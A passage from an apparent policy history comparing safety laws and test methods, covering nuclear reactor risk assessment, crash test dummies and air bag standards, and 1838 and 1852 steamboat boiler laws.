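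Defenders of the study mostly disputed the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the risk estimates were probably too high by a factor of 12. But even this defence found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It also said, in a passage quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, that it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The NRC still let its staff use the method where the data were good enough, but Tom Murley, who later ran its reactor office, remembered a "chilling effect".

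### Three Mile Island

About two months later, on 28 March 1979, pumps in the secondary cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours while the operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted, though the containment kept in nearly all the radiation.

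The accident combined a small leak with operator error, two of the main dangers that Rasmussen's team had identified and that the Lewis panel had drawn attention to six months earlier. The team had not predicted this exact sequence. They had studied a different make of reactor, and none of their sequences for Surry had operators turning off necessary pumps because they misread an instrument. A single accident also cannot confirm a frequency of one in 20,000.

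Two official inquiries then recommended more work on accident probabilities. One, commissioned by the NRC and led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, criticised the agency for being slow to use the method. Saul Levine, who had run the Reactor Safety Study day to day and now directed the NRC's research, had already started trying to fill the study's gaps. After the accident, national laboratories began studying earthquakes, fires and human error, and a West German team did a similar study of the Biblis plant. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered the method important for reviewing licences, writing requirements and choosing research.

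### From safety goals to the policy of 1995

Farmer's idea of a limit returned in the NRC's safety goals, which it published in trial form in 1983 and made final in 1986. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to either the risk of dying in an accident or the risk of dying of cancer. The NRC did not make these goals a licensing test. In 1983 it had warned that different teams carried out their analyses inconsistently and that large uncertainties remained.

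According to a 1984 review of the field, *probabilistic risk assessment*, as the method was now called, typically put severe core damage at around once in 10,000 reactor-years. The true rate might differ from these estimates by a factor of about 10 for accidents that began inside the plant, and by a factor of 10 to 30 for those that began with an earthquake, fire or flood. There had been too few accidents to check the estimates directly.

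The NRC nevertheless found the method good at locating weak points, many of which companies could fix cheaply. In November 1988 it asked every plant's owner to look for weaknesses specific to that plant. Two plants with similar reactors might have different pumps, cables or procedures, so a study of Surry could not identify the problems at other plants. The NRC encouraged owners to use risk assessment but accepted other methods. In the same year it issued a rule on the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, a danger Rasmussen's team had identified 13 years earlier.

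The NRC published two drafts of its successor to the Reactor Safety Study, inviting public comment on the first and sending the second to two groups of reviewers. The final version, published in 1990, covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, and estimated the chance of a core melt at between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's figure falls inside that range, which gives it some support, but two studies that make the same assumptions can both be wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that such assessments assumed that the vessel holding the core would never fail and that plants always met safety requirements, although companies reported more than a thousand violations a year.

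In 1991 the safeguards committee complained that NRC staff were using risk assessment inconsistently. The agency reviewed its practice and in August 1995 adopted a formal policy that staff should use risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, and alongside the older worst-case analysis. Staff could use it to remove needlessly cautious requirements as well as to justify new ones.

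### A science that no licensing rule required

No reactor licence depended on a calculation of accident probabilities when the AEC hired Rasmussen. The 1970 environmental law came closest to requiring one, since it forced the AEC to explain why it was ignoring the worst accidents. The AEC had been answering with expert judgement, and it paid for Rasmussen's study only when senators, courts and a rival agency stopped accepting that answer. The AEC wanted the study to defend existing plants, but the study listed weaknesses in them instead.

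Some form of the method would probably have emerged anyway. Farmer was working on it in Britain, and General Electric had wanted it for years because it expected the numbers to lead to easier rules. General Electric was an exception to the pattern Wagner describes, in which companies rarely volunteer to measure their own dangers.

The episode gives some support to those who would wait for the science. If Congress had required every plant in 1972 to prove that the chance of a core melt was less than one in a million, companies could have submitted figures like General Electric's one in 400 trillion, and few officials would have known how to check them. Because the NRC had no such requirement, it could disown Rasmussen's numbers in 1979 without casting doubt on its licences, and researchers had time to improve the method. Plants were still regulated throughout, under worst-case rules. The delay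 also had a drawback. By the time of Three Mile Island, the NRC had done too little about the finding on small leaks and operator error that the AEC had published in 1974.

Risk assessment entered the licensing rules slowly. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes policy statements and other initiatives from the mid-2000s that produced no formal change. In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, an optional licensing route, which took effect in April. eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* (2026) requires applicants who choose this route to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination, and to update it at least every five years. They must still analyse a set of prescribed accidents using cautious assumptions. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that under the two older routes, risk assessment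 mostly supplements the traditional analysis.

The NRC now wants to use risk more widely in the older rules too. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a September proposal that would, among other changes, match earthquake requirements more closely to risk. The proposal is part of a rewrite of the agency's regulations that President Trump ordered in 2025. In a letter released the same month by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of 27 rulemakings on safety.

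## The 1966 US vehicle safety law and the crash test dummy

Car crashes, unlike reactor accidents, were easy to stage. Engineers had been staging them for decades by the time Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, but they still had no agreed way to tell what a crash would have done to the people inside.

### Cadavers, rocket sleds and the first dummies

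At Wayne State University in Detroit, the engineer Herbert Lissner and the neurosurgeon E. S. Gurdjian had been studying head injuries since 1939. They dropped cadavers' heads onto hard surfaces to find out what it took to crack a skull, and struck anaesthetised animals to find out what caused concussion. By 1960 Lissner and his colleagues had drawn a curve showing that the longer a blow lasted, the less deceleration it took to injure the head.

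Researchers at Cornell University studied real accidents. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash while training as a pilot in the First World War, started a project there in 1942 on how people survive crashes. In the 1950s his successors collected police and medical reports on thousands of car crashes and found that people thrown out of the car were much more likely to die. Car makers then fitted stronger door latches to their 1956 models, although no law required them.

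The US Air Force wanted to know how much force a pilot could take. In December 1954, one of its doctors, John Stapp, had himself strapped to a rocket sled that went from 632 miles an hour to a stop in 1.4 seconds. His deceleration peaked at 46 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity), and he recovered. This was encouraging for car designers because it meant a well-restrained person could survive a much harder stop than most crashes produce.

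In 1949 the Air Force bought a dummy to test ejection seats in conditions too dangerous for volunteers. Two companies, Sierra Engineering and Alderson Research Laboratories, later sold versions for cars. These dummies were about the right size and weight, but their necks and chests varied, so two of them could record quite different forces in identical crashes. In 1966, specialists knew a fair amount about what injures people but had no test method for whole cars. Government bodies had paid for much of the research, and Ford and Chrysler had contributed to Cornell's.

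### "Stated in objective terms"

The Act required every safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". According to the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the main ruling on the Act's meaning, a House committee explained that measurement rather than opinion should settle whether a car complied. Congress did not require premarket approval. Carmakers certified their own cars, and the government could test them afterwards and seek fines. Carmakers therefore had good reason to want tests that gave the same result whether they or the government ran them.

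Congress wanted the first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after President Johnson signed the Act, and it told the new agency to base them on existing standards. The agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took what it could from the federal government's specifications for the cars it bought and from the recommended practices of the Society of Automotive Engineers. It issued 20 standards on the day they were due.

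The brake standard was one of them. It referred manufacturers to a road test code that the Society had published in 1966, so engineers had brake tests before the government required them. The more detailed procedure that Dean Ball quotes came later, but it refined an existing method. His example therefore supports putting science first, at least for brakes.

Congress had in effect followed Ball's order for the first standards and reversed it for later ones, which the agency could make more demanding. The first version of Standard 208, published in February 1967, only required makers to install seat belts. A companion, Standard 209, set requirements for the belts, including their colourfastness and resistance to micro-organisms. Neither standard addressed what would happen to a person in a crash.

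### Standard 208 and the air bag

Most people did not wear their belts. Around 1970, 20 to 30 percent used lap belts, and only 1 to 5 percent used a lap and shoulder belt together. In July 1969 the agency announced that it wanted air bags in new cars by January 1972. An air bag is a passive restraint, which means it protects people without their having to do anything.

The agency then issued 24 notices on the subject in about three years, many of them in response to makers' objections. The March 1971 version, as later amended, gave makers some choice at first, including belts with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people in the front had buckled up. From August 1975, it required every new car to protect all its occupants passively. The tests included a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a wall, head-on or at an angle of up to 30 degrees; a 20-mile-an-hour blow to the side; and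 a 30-mile-an-hour rollover. In the wall and side tests, instruments inside a dummy measured the forces on critical parts of its body, and each reading had to stay below a limit.

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers sued over this standard. It was written as a performance standard, but the makers said that only an air bag could meet it, and the court found no evidence to the contrary.

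They had reasonable grounds for preferring belts. A Swedish study of more than 28,000 crashes had found no deaths below 60 miles an hour among people wearing a lap and shoulder belt. Belts also worked better when a car rolled over or hit several things in turn. But air bags spread the force over more of the body and did not require people to remember or choose to buckle up. The judges thought neither device clearly superior and left the choice to the agency.

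### A new device, but not a new ruler

The makers also argued that the Act did not let the agency require technology that was not ready. The court disagreed, noting that a House committee had refused the industry's request to tie standards to the industry's own pace of innovation. It held that the agency could demand performance that makers could reach only by spending more on research, but could not demand the impossible or put a company out of business. It also said the agency should reconsider its deadlines if development went badly.

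Standard 208 required carmakers to use a dummy that met the Society of Automotive Engineers' Recommended Practice J963. The judges found that J963 allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, and that the neck's stiffness affected the forces on the head. They also found its specifications for the chest and the construction of the head too loose. The Society's own subcommittee had said in 1971 that engineers had written J963 for research and should treat it only as a guide.

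Suppose the limit for a head reading is 1,000. A maker crashes a car with a flexible-necked dummy and gets 900, and the agency crashes an identical car with a stiff-necked one and gets 1,100. Both dummies satisfy J963, so the same model of car passes the maker's test and fails the agency's.

The agency claimed only that the dummy was the best available, not that it was adequate. It promised better specifications later and said it would not penalise a maker if differences between dummies explained differing test results. The court called this assurance "illusory" because an official would have to decide whether the dummies had caused the difference, and the Act was meant to exclude such judgements. It struck out the dummy specifications and delayed the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a better dummy.

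The court considered a test "objective" if it gave identical results under identical conditions and if instruments decided the outcome. This is close to what the OECD's guide to judging tests calls reliability. The makers had also complained that the dummy poorly predicted what happens to people, which is a question of relevance, but the judges expressly declined to rule on this. They might have accepted a device that looked nothing like a person if every copy gave the same reading.

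The court allowed the government to require a safety device before it was finished, but not before there was a dependable way to test it. The car makers in 1972 lacked both a finished air bag and a dependable way to judge one, whereas the Missouri power company had lacked only a way to comply. Arguments about technology-forcing laws often treat these two problems as one.

### Judge Miller's objection

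Judge William Miller of the Sixth Circuit agreed that the agency could require manufacturers to develop new technology, but he would have upheld the dummy too. He noted that the Act mentions safety standards and "methods for inspecting and testing" separately, and requires only the standards to be objective. He took "objective" to mean measurable, so a limit on the force to a person's chest qualified even if the instrument still needed work.

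He also saw no reason why the agency could order carmakers to invent an air bag but not to improve a dummy. A Senate committee had written in 1966 that carmakers' spending on safety research was "relatively small" and that they could do more. He thought the majority had things in the wrong order and that its decision would postpone a life-saving device indefinitely.

Miller was right that car companies could do the work, as General Motors soon showed. But if each maker refined its own dummy, a maker could choose one that made the test easier to pass, and the same limit would mean something different at Ford than at Chrysler. Everyone had to use the same design, and only the agency was in a position to choose it. The majority's opinion did not stop the agency from asking companies for help or copying their designs.

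In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit kept the interlock requirement for August 1973 but dropped the dummy readings that went with it. The immediate effect was that front belts returned to the older kind of test and had to meet only Standard 209. The agency could still check how strong the webbing was, but no longer how well the belt protected its wearer in a crash.

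### A General Motors dummy becomes the government's

General Motors had offered the agency improvements to J963 before the ruling, and it needed consistent readings for its own air bag work. Its engineers combined parts from the two rival dummy makers, so they called the resulting dummies "Hybrid". Humanetics' *Hybrid II 50th Male*, a page by a current dummy manufacturer, describes the second version as the first repeatable and reproducible dummy that the government required for car safety tests. The dummy represents a man of average height and weight.

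NHTSA adopted the Hybrid II on 1 August 1973, about eight months after the *Chrysler* decision. To do so, it created Part 572 of the federal code, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) still describes as a set of tools for measuring how well cars protect people. NHTSA staff attribute both the new part and the more detailed specifications to the court's ruling (Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, in *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, 2005).

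Crash test dummies had existed for more than twenty years before anyone made them consistent enough to determine whether a product was legal. The agency adopted a consistent one four years after it first proposed requiring air bags. Research laboratories could tolerate variation between dummies because they could use the same one throughout an experiment, but the standard made variation a problem for every company that had to certify a car. This is better evidence that a legal demand produced a test method than anything in the drug or reactor cases, although General Motors already had a usable dummy and a quarter-century of injury research to build on.

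Under the 1966 Act, a flawed test could fail a safe car, so a car maker had reason to supply a reliable test instrument itself. Wagner's account of company incentives would not lead one to expect this, because she was describing firms that gain when nobody can measure the harm they do.

The Hybrid II gave repeatable results but was less good at reproducing how a human body responds in a crash. General Motors produced a more lifelike successor, the Hybrid III, in 1976, after building a forerunner of it under a government contract. Its designers used tests with volunteers and cadavers to develop the neck and chest. NHTSA accepted the Hybrid III as an alternative in 1986 but did not require it until the late 1990s, when the agency dropped the Hybrid II from these crash tests.

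NHTSA now checks every new dummy at length. Rhule and colleagues describe how staff take several apart, compare each piece with the drawings, and then test the dummies in the laboratory, on sleds and in cars. For a dummy of a ten-year-old child, one manufacturer designed the top half and another the bottom half, and each then built the other's half from drawings. NHTSA bought a whole dummy from each company and assembled a third from the two original halves. The specified weight was 77.61 pounds, plus or minus two, and the two companies' dummies weighed 77.15 and 78.08 pounds.

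Air bags were slow to arrive even after a good dummy was available. General Motors sold as many as 10,000 cars with air bags between the 1974 and 1976 model years, then stopped, citing a lack of interest. Drivers hated the interlock, which kept a car from starting until the front seat belts were fastened, and in October 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring it. One administration ordered passive restraints in 1977, and the next withdrew the order in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the withdrawal was arbitrary.

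In 1984 the government required air bags or automatic belts, phasing them in from the 1987 models. A 1991 law then required front air bags in all new cars built from September 1997, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010). Miller had predicted an indefinite delay. The delay lasted a generation, but the missing dummy caused less than a year of it.

### The head injury criterion

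A dummy's head contains sensors that record its acceleration many times in each thousandth of a second or so of the crash, and somebody has to turn that record into a pass or a fail. Since 1972 NHTSA has used the *head injury criterion*:

HIC = the maximum, over all time windows in the crash, of (average acceleration in g)^2.5 × (length of the window in seconds)

A computer tries every possible start and end time and keeps the highest result. If the head slows at a steady 60 g for 0.036 seconds, the calculation is:

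60^2.5 × 0.036 = 27,885 × 0.036 ≈ 1,004

That score is just over the old limit of 1,000, so the car fails. Because acceleration is raised to the power of 2.5, it affects the score more than duration does. At 120 g, twice the acceleration, the head would reach the same score in less than a fifth of the time.

The formula comes from the Wayne State curve. Charles Gadd, an engineer at General Motors, plotted the results on logarithmic paper and found that they fell roughly along a straight line, whose slope gave him the exponent. He proposed 1,000 as the danger level in 1966, the year of the Act. In 1971 John Versace of Ford argued that Gadd's formula did not match the way the Wayne State researchers had averaged their data, and suggested the version that NHTSA adopted the next year. The law made the head injury criterion compulsory, but company engineers had already worked out its main parts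 by the time the agency needed them.

For short blows, the curve behind the criterion was based on only a handful of cadaver heads. A cadaver can't get a concussion, so the researchers used a cracked skull as a sign that a living person would have had one. The criterion, itself a surrogate for injury, therefore relies on skull fracture as a surrogate for concussion.

The score also overstated the danger of long, relatively gentle decelerations. Stapp endured more than 25 g for about 1.1 seconds on his sled. Assuming his head slowed at the same rate as the sled, he would have scored more than 3,400, yet he recovered. In 1986 NHTSA limited the time window used to calculate the score to 0.036 seconds. Under that limit, Stapp would have scored only about 520, even at his peak of 46 g.

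The present limit, set in 2000, is a score of 700 over no more than 0.015 seconds. It is stricter than the old limit for short blows and more lenient for longer ones. A steady 80 g for 0.015 seconds scores about 859, which would have passed before but now fails. The 60 g blow that failed the old limit now scores about 418 and passes.

The criterion leaves out rotation, which can tear brain tissue even when the head does not hit anything very hard. It also does not account for the direction of the blow or the person's age. The limit does not sharply divide safe from unsafe. Priya Prasad of Ford and Harold Mertz of General Motors estimated in 1985 that about 16 percent of adults would suffer a life-threatening brain injury at a score of 1,000. Still, a car that scores 400 is very likely to protect heads better than one that scores 1,400, and engineers could use that difference to improve designs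 long before anyone had a good theory of brain injury.

### The people the dummy did not represent

When air bags became common in the 1990s, they began to kill people in crashes that would otherwise have been minor. In September 1995 a five-month-old girl in California died in a crash that changed her car's speed by less than 10 miles an hour. Her parents had strapped her properly into a rear-facing child seat, which put her head next to the passenger air bag.

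NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) gives an official count of 296 deaths caused by air bags by January 2009. The dead were 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers, and 33 of the drivers were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches. The worst year was 1997, with 52 deaths. By January 2009 air bags had also saved an estimated 28,244 lives, or about 95 for every person they killed.

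At first, passenger air bags had a much worse ratio of lives saved to deaths caused than driver air bags did. According to NHTSA, by November 1996 they had saved an estimated 164 people and killed 32, all but one of them children.

An air bag has to fill before the person reaches it, so it comes out of the dashboard with great force. The people killed by air bags were all very close to them when they inflated, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, the May 2000 rule responding to the deaths. Of the 183 children killed by passenger air bags, 115 were unbelted or badly belted and had slid forward when the driver braked.

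Standard 208 could not reveal this because it tested air bags with a dummy of an average man, sitting unbelted in a normal position, in a crash at up to 30 miles an hour. It did not require tests with dummies of children or small women, or with braking before the crash, and passing at 30 miles an hour did not guarantee safety at 10.

Specialists already knew about the danger. The Sixth Circuit's 1972 opinion mentions the risk to people sitting out of position, and reports that one manufacturer, Eaton, expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard soon. Once the agency had an approved dummy and a set of limits, manufacturers had to meet those limits in tests with the dummy, but the standard did not require them to check the risk to a child near the dashboard.

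Automakers argued that their air bags had to be powerful because the test required them to stop an unbelted man at 30 miles an hour. In March 1997 NHTSA let them certify cars with a gentler sled test instead. In their 1998 models, they cut how fast pressure rose in the bag by about 22 percent for drivers and 14 percent for passengers. The rate of deaths caused by air bags was 66 percent lower in those cars than in the 1996 and 1997 models over the same length of time on the road, partly because parents had started putting children in the back seat.

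The makers' explanation does not hold up well. NHTSA's *High Speed Unbelted Test Requirement of FMVSS No. 208* (2000) reports that the agency put 14 models from 1998 and 1999 through the 30-mile-an-hour crash test with unbelted dummies the size of an average man. Twelve met every limit for the driver and thirteen for the passenger, so most of the gentler air bags could have passed the old test too. The standard had not forced makers to build the dangerous ones, but it gave them no reason to build gentler ones.

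### The rule of 2000 and the female dummies

The rule of 2000 added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old to the existing dummy of an average man. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2001) explains how the dummies are used in tests. Makers could fit a sensor that turned the passenger air bag off when a child was in the seat, but then had to show that it detected child dummies that were sitting, kneeling, standing or lying down. Or they could design an air bag that inflated gently enough to pass a test with a child dummy leaning against the dashboard. For the driver's side, testers could press the small-woman dummy against the steering wheel. Makers phased in these requirements from September 2003.

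Small changes in procedure still had large effects. In an Acura, the dummy representing a small woman in the driver's seat recorded a neck injury score of 1.29, against a limit of 1.0. When NHTSA moved the seat back three inches and repeated the crash, the score fell to 0.74.

Air bag deaths kept falling, to two in 2007 and one in 2008, and NHTSA stopped publishing regular counts. Better designs, public campaigns and the new rule overlapped, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. NHTSA notes that nearly 90 percent of the deaths were in vehicles made before 1998, which suggests that the early redesign did more than the rule.

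The 2000 rule raised the top test speed for belted dummies from 30 to 35 miles an hour, but only for the dummy representing an average man, because NHTSA had little information on whether carmakers could meet the requirement with the small female dummy. NHTSA extended the higher speed to the female dummy in 2006. In January 2025 it revised the specification for that dummy's chest jacket, acknowledging that no jacket made since 2000 had met the old one (NHTSA, 2025). In November 2025 the government released the design of a more advanced female dummy, the THOR-05F, which has more sensors and a body modelled on women's anatomy. Carmakers did not have to use it yet, because NHTSA still had to add it to the regulations.

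### From standards to recalls

The law professor Jerry Mashaw and the lawyer David Harfst took a gloomier view of cases like *Chrysler*, arguing in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that court review drove NHTSA away from writing standards. Judges examined each new standard closely and sent several back, but they made recalls easy. In a 1975 case about failing truck wheels, a federal appeals court let the agency prove a defect largely by showing that a significant number of wheels had broken. By the later 1970s the agency was issuing few important standards and recalling millions of cars. Mashaw and Harfst found little evidence that recalls saved many lives, since most crashes have nothing to do with defects.

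The truck brake standard reviewed in the Ninth Circuit's *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) fits their argument well. In 1970 NHTSA proposed that heavy trucks must stop from 60 miles an hour within 217 feet without locking their wheels for more than a moment. Most makers concluded that they needed computerised antilock brakes. The agency lengthened the allowed distance four times, eventually to 293 feet, and the standard took effect for trucks in March 1975. The court found that the standard was neither reasonable nor practicable when it took effect.

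But the judges' reasons concerned safety. One trucking company checked its trailers and found that 65 percent of the antilock devices did not work properly. Radio interference could make brakes fail without warning, and the bus company Greyhound disconnected the devices on delivery. NHTSA had hardly tested the devices' reliability, and it tested only three tractor-trailers after the standard took effect.

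The truck case is the best argument in the history of the 1966 Act for waiting to regulate. The agency had an objective test, since it could measure stopping distance, but it had no evidence about how the new equipment would hold up on the road. In 1995, after a two-year trial on about 200 trucks, it again required antilock brakes on heavy trucks, and this time the requirement lasted.

Several replies to Mashaw and Harfst give more weight to politics. Congress itself ended the interlock requirement, and a new administration withdrew the order for passive restraints. The Supreme Court later pushed the agency back towards a standard. In 1974 Congress also required manufacturers to repair defects free of charge, which made recalls more attractive whatever the courts did. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the broader claim that procedure and court review keep agencies from issuing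 rules, and reported in 2012 that agencies had continued to issue many rules fairly quickly.

What rules demand can change even if their number does not. In a 2017 sequel, Mashaw and Harfst argued that NHTSA had settled into requiring technology that carmakers were already installing. Court review probably made the agency more cautious about requiring them to develop new technology. But in *Chrysler*, the judges upheld its power to do so, and their objection to the dummy led to a better one within a year.

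### Lives saved

In the latest official estimate, NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. But the underlying research, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), separates the effects of the rules from what manufacturers did voluntarily, and attributes about 63 percent of the benefits to the rules. If the prevented deaths divide in the same proportion, the rules prevented about 540,000.

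They estimated that the equipment cost just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the fuel needed to carry its weight. They put the benefits at $17.3 trillion, most of it the value people place on staying alive and healthy. Counting only the economic losses avoided, such as medical bills and lost work, the benefits were $3.7 trillion.

Researchers made these estimates by taking real crashes and calculating how many more people would have died without each piece of equipment. They assumed that people would have driven the same way without it. Sam Peltzman, who estimated the cost of the drug law, argued in 1975 that drivers take more risks when they feel safer. He compared deaths after 1966 with what earlier trends predicted and found no overall reduction, which he attributed to this extra risk-taking. Later studies have mostly found that drivers respond this way much less than he claimed.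 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, reported in 2003 that mandatory seat belt laws saved lives, and they found no sign of more dangerous driving.

The division of lives saved between rules and voluntary action is also uncertain, because carmakers sometimes install equipment early when they expect a rule. Even if the rules saved only 270,000 lives, half the estimated 540,000, the Act would still be one of the most successful safety laws in the comparison.

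Much of that success did not depend on the dummy. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports an earlier NHTSA estimate that seat belts accounted for more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives saved by 2012. Makers had to install belts under the borrowed standards of 1967, when the agency was still checking the strength of the webbing. The belts did little for most people until states began requiring drivers to wear them, since only 14 percent of drivers wore one in 1983.

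## Two laws that produced little science: steamboat boilers in 1838 and chemicals in 1976

The car law of 1966 required objective standards, so the government soon had to find a crash-test dummy that gave consistent results. The steamboat act of 1838, the first federal safety law for an American industry, required owners to have their boilers inspected but did not specify what inspectors should test, although government-funded experiments had already shown most of what was needed. The EPA had usable tests for chemicals, but under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 it could seldom order companies to run them.

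### Why boilers burst

Steamboats on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers ran on high-pressure steam. A typical boiler was an iron cylinder about 42 inches across and 32 feet long, with plates a quarter of an inch thick. Two large tubes called flues carried hot gases from the fire through the water inside, which kept the flues from overheating. If the water fell below the top of a flue, the exposed iron grew hot and weak, and the steam pressure could crush the flue.

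Most explosions happened at or near docks, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), an economic study of steamboat safety. The engine drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning so they could leave sooner, and the water boiled away. A U.S. Senate committee reported in 1840 that western boats tended to lean over at their many stops, which could leave a flue uncovered by water.

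Engineers knew that low water was dangerous, but not why. In one theory, water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. In another, fresh water turned instantly to steam on the hot metal and burst the boiler. If the second theory was right, an engineer who noticed low water would be foolish to add more.

In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed perhaps 60 people at Memphis. The Treasury then agreed to give the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for craftsmen and scientists, about $1,500 for experiments. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first federal money for private research. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache directed the work. His team built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, fitted them with gauges and thermometers, and blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry.

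They found that water did not break down into explosive gases. Adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. A slow build-up of steam could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one, which western steamboat men had not believed. A second team, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

The Institute reported its findings in 1836 and 1837 and gave Congress a draft law. The draft required inspectors to test each boiler with water at three times its working pressure, and builders to use approved metals in plates of a minimum thickness.

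### Sound and fit for use

Congress did not act until the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, passed that July, left out almost everything the Institute had proposed. Under the act, a federal judge appointed inspectors, who examined boilers every six months and gave an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid each inspector five dollars.

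Two honest inspectors could disagree about the same boiler without either breaking the law. *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw 2008), a history of early American administration, reports that judges often knew little about the inspectors they appointed. Boats travelled through several districts, so owners could pick the most lenient inspector, and inspectors who wanted the fees had a reason to be lenient. Even a careful inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler, and Langlois and colleagues consider visual inspection without a pressure test essentially useless.

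The act otherwise relied on liability and punishment after accidents. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner showed otherwise, and a crew member whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. Juries were reluctant to convict. In the act's first decade federal prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted later had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay them. This record is a poor precedent for Ball's suggestion that liability law can restrain makers until standards are ready.

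The act did contain some exact instructions, and two of them went badly. Owners had to replace steering ropes with iron rods or chains, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843. Crews also had to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, and by 1848 the commissioner of patents was hearing that this could cause an explosion. People who want science before regulation could fairly cite both as examples of legislators guessing at engineering, though Congress had not needed to guess about the boilers.

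### Pressure tests and salaried inspectors

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much longer law for passenger steamers that set out how to test boilers. Inspectors filled the boiler with water and pumped up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would usually split and leak instead of exploding. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, with good quarter-inch plates, had to withstand 165 pounds per square inch before it could run at 110. The law required inspectors to rate other boilers by comparing their strength with this one's.

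Engineers can make that comparison with a simple formula for the stress in the wall of a cylinder:

stress = pressure × radius ÷ plate thickness

For the standard boiler, the stress is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. A boiler of the same width with plates only three-sixteenths of an inch thick reaches that stress at 82.5 pounds of steam pressure. An inspector would therefore allow about 82 pounds and test at about 124. This was close to a true test method.

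A cold-water test could not show what would happen if the crew let the water run low. The law therefore required a pump that worked while the boat was stopped and kept the water at least four inches above the flues. Boilers also needed gauges, as well as soft alloy plugs that would melt and release steam if the boiler got too hot. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. They received salaries instead of fees and licensed engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to write further rules.

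The table shows averages of the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues calculated for western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–1837, before the first law | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–1843, after the first law | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–1852, before the second law | 8.2 | 105 |
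| 1853–1857, after the second law | 2.4 | 19 |

The 1838 law probably did not succeed, although it looks successful here. Steamboat travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, and explosion rates in 1831 and 1832 were already about as low as they were just after the act. Once the economists allowed for this long decline, they found no significant effect from the law.

They did find a large effect from the law of 1852. By their estimates, the earlier trend would have led to about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but there were 47. Better pumps and glass water gauges were also spreading then and may explain part of the difference. But the rate fell by almost three-quarters in 1853, the year the law took effect, which is very fast for a change caused by equipment that spread gradually.

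Official figures at the time showed an even bigger fall in deaths, from 1,571 in the five years before the law to 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the first number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the first number to allow for this still leaves a fall of about 60 percent.

### Science that Congress already had

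People who wanted science before regulation would have been right to object to the phrase "fit for use", but they would have had little reason to ask for more time. The Institute had finished its main report two years before the 1838 act. France had had more sophisticated boiler rules since 1823, and the Institute's journal had published translations of them. The steamboat case therefore supports writing known science into the law, but it is little help in deciding what to do when the science doesn't exist yet.

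The 1852 law also followed the science only loosely. Congress halved the Institute's recommended test pressure, to one and a half times the working pressure, for no scientific reason that Mashaw could find. He credits the law's success mostly to its permanent inspectors. That is plausible, but the pressure test and the inspectors began at the same time, so the accident figures cannot separate their effects.

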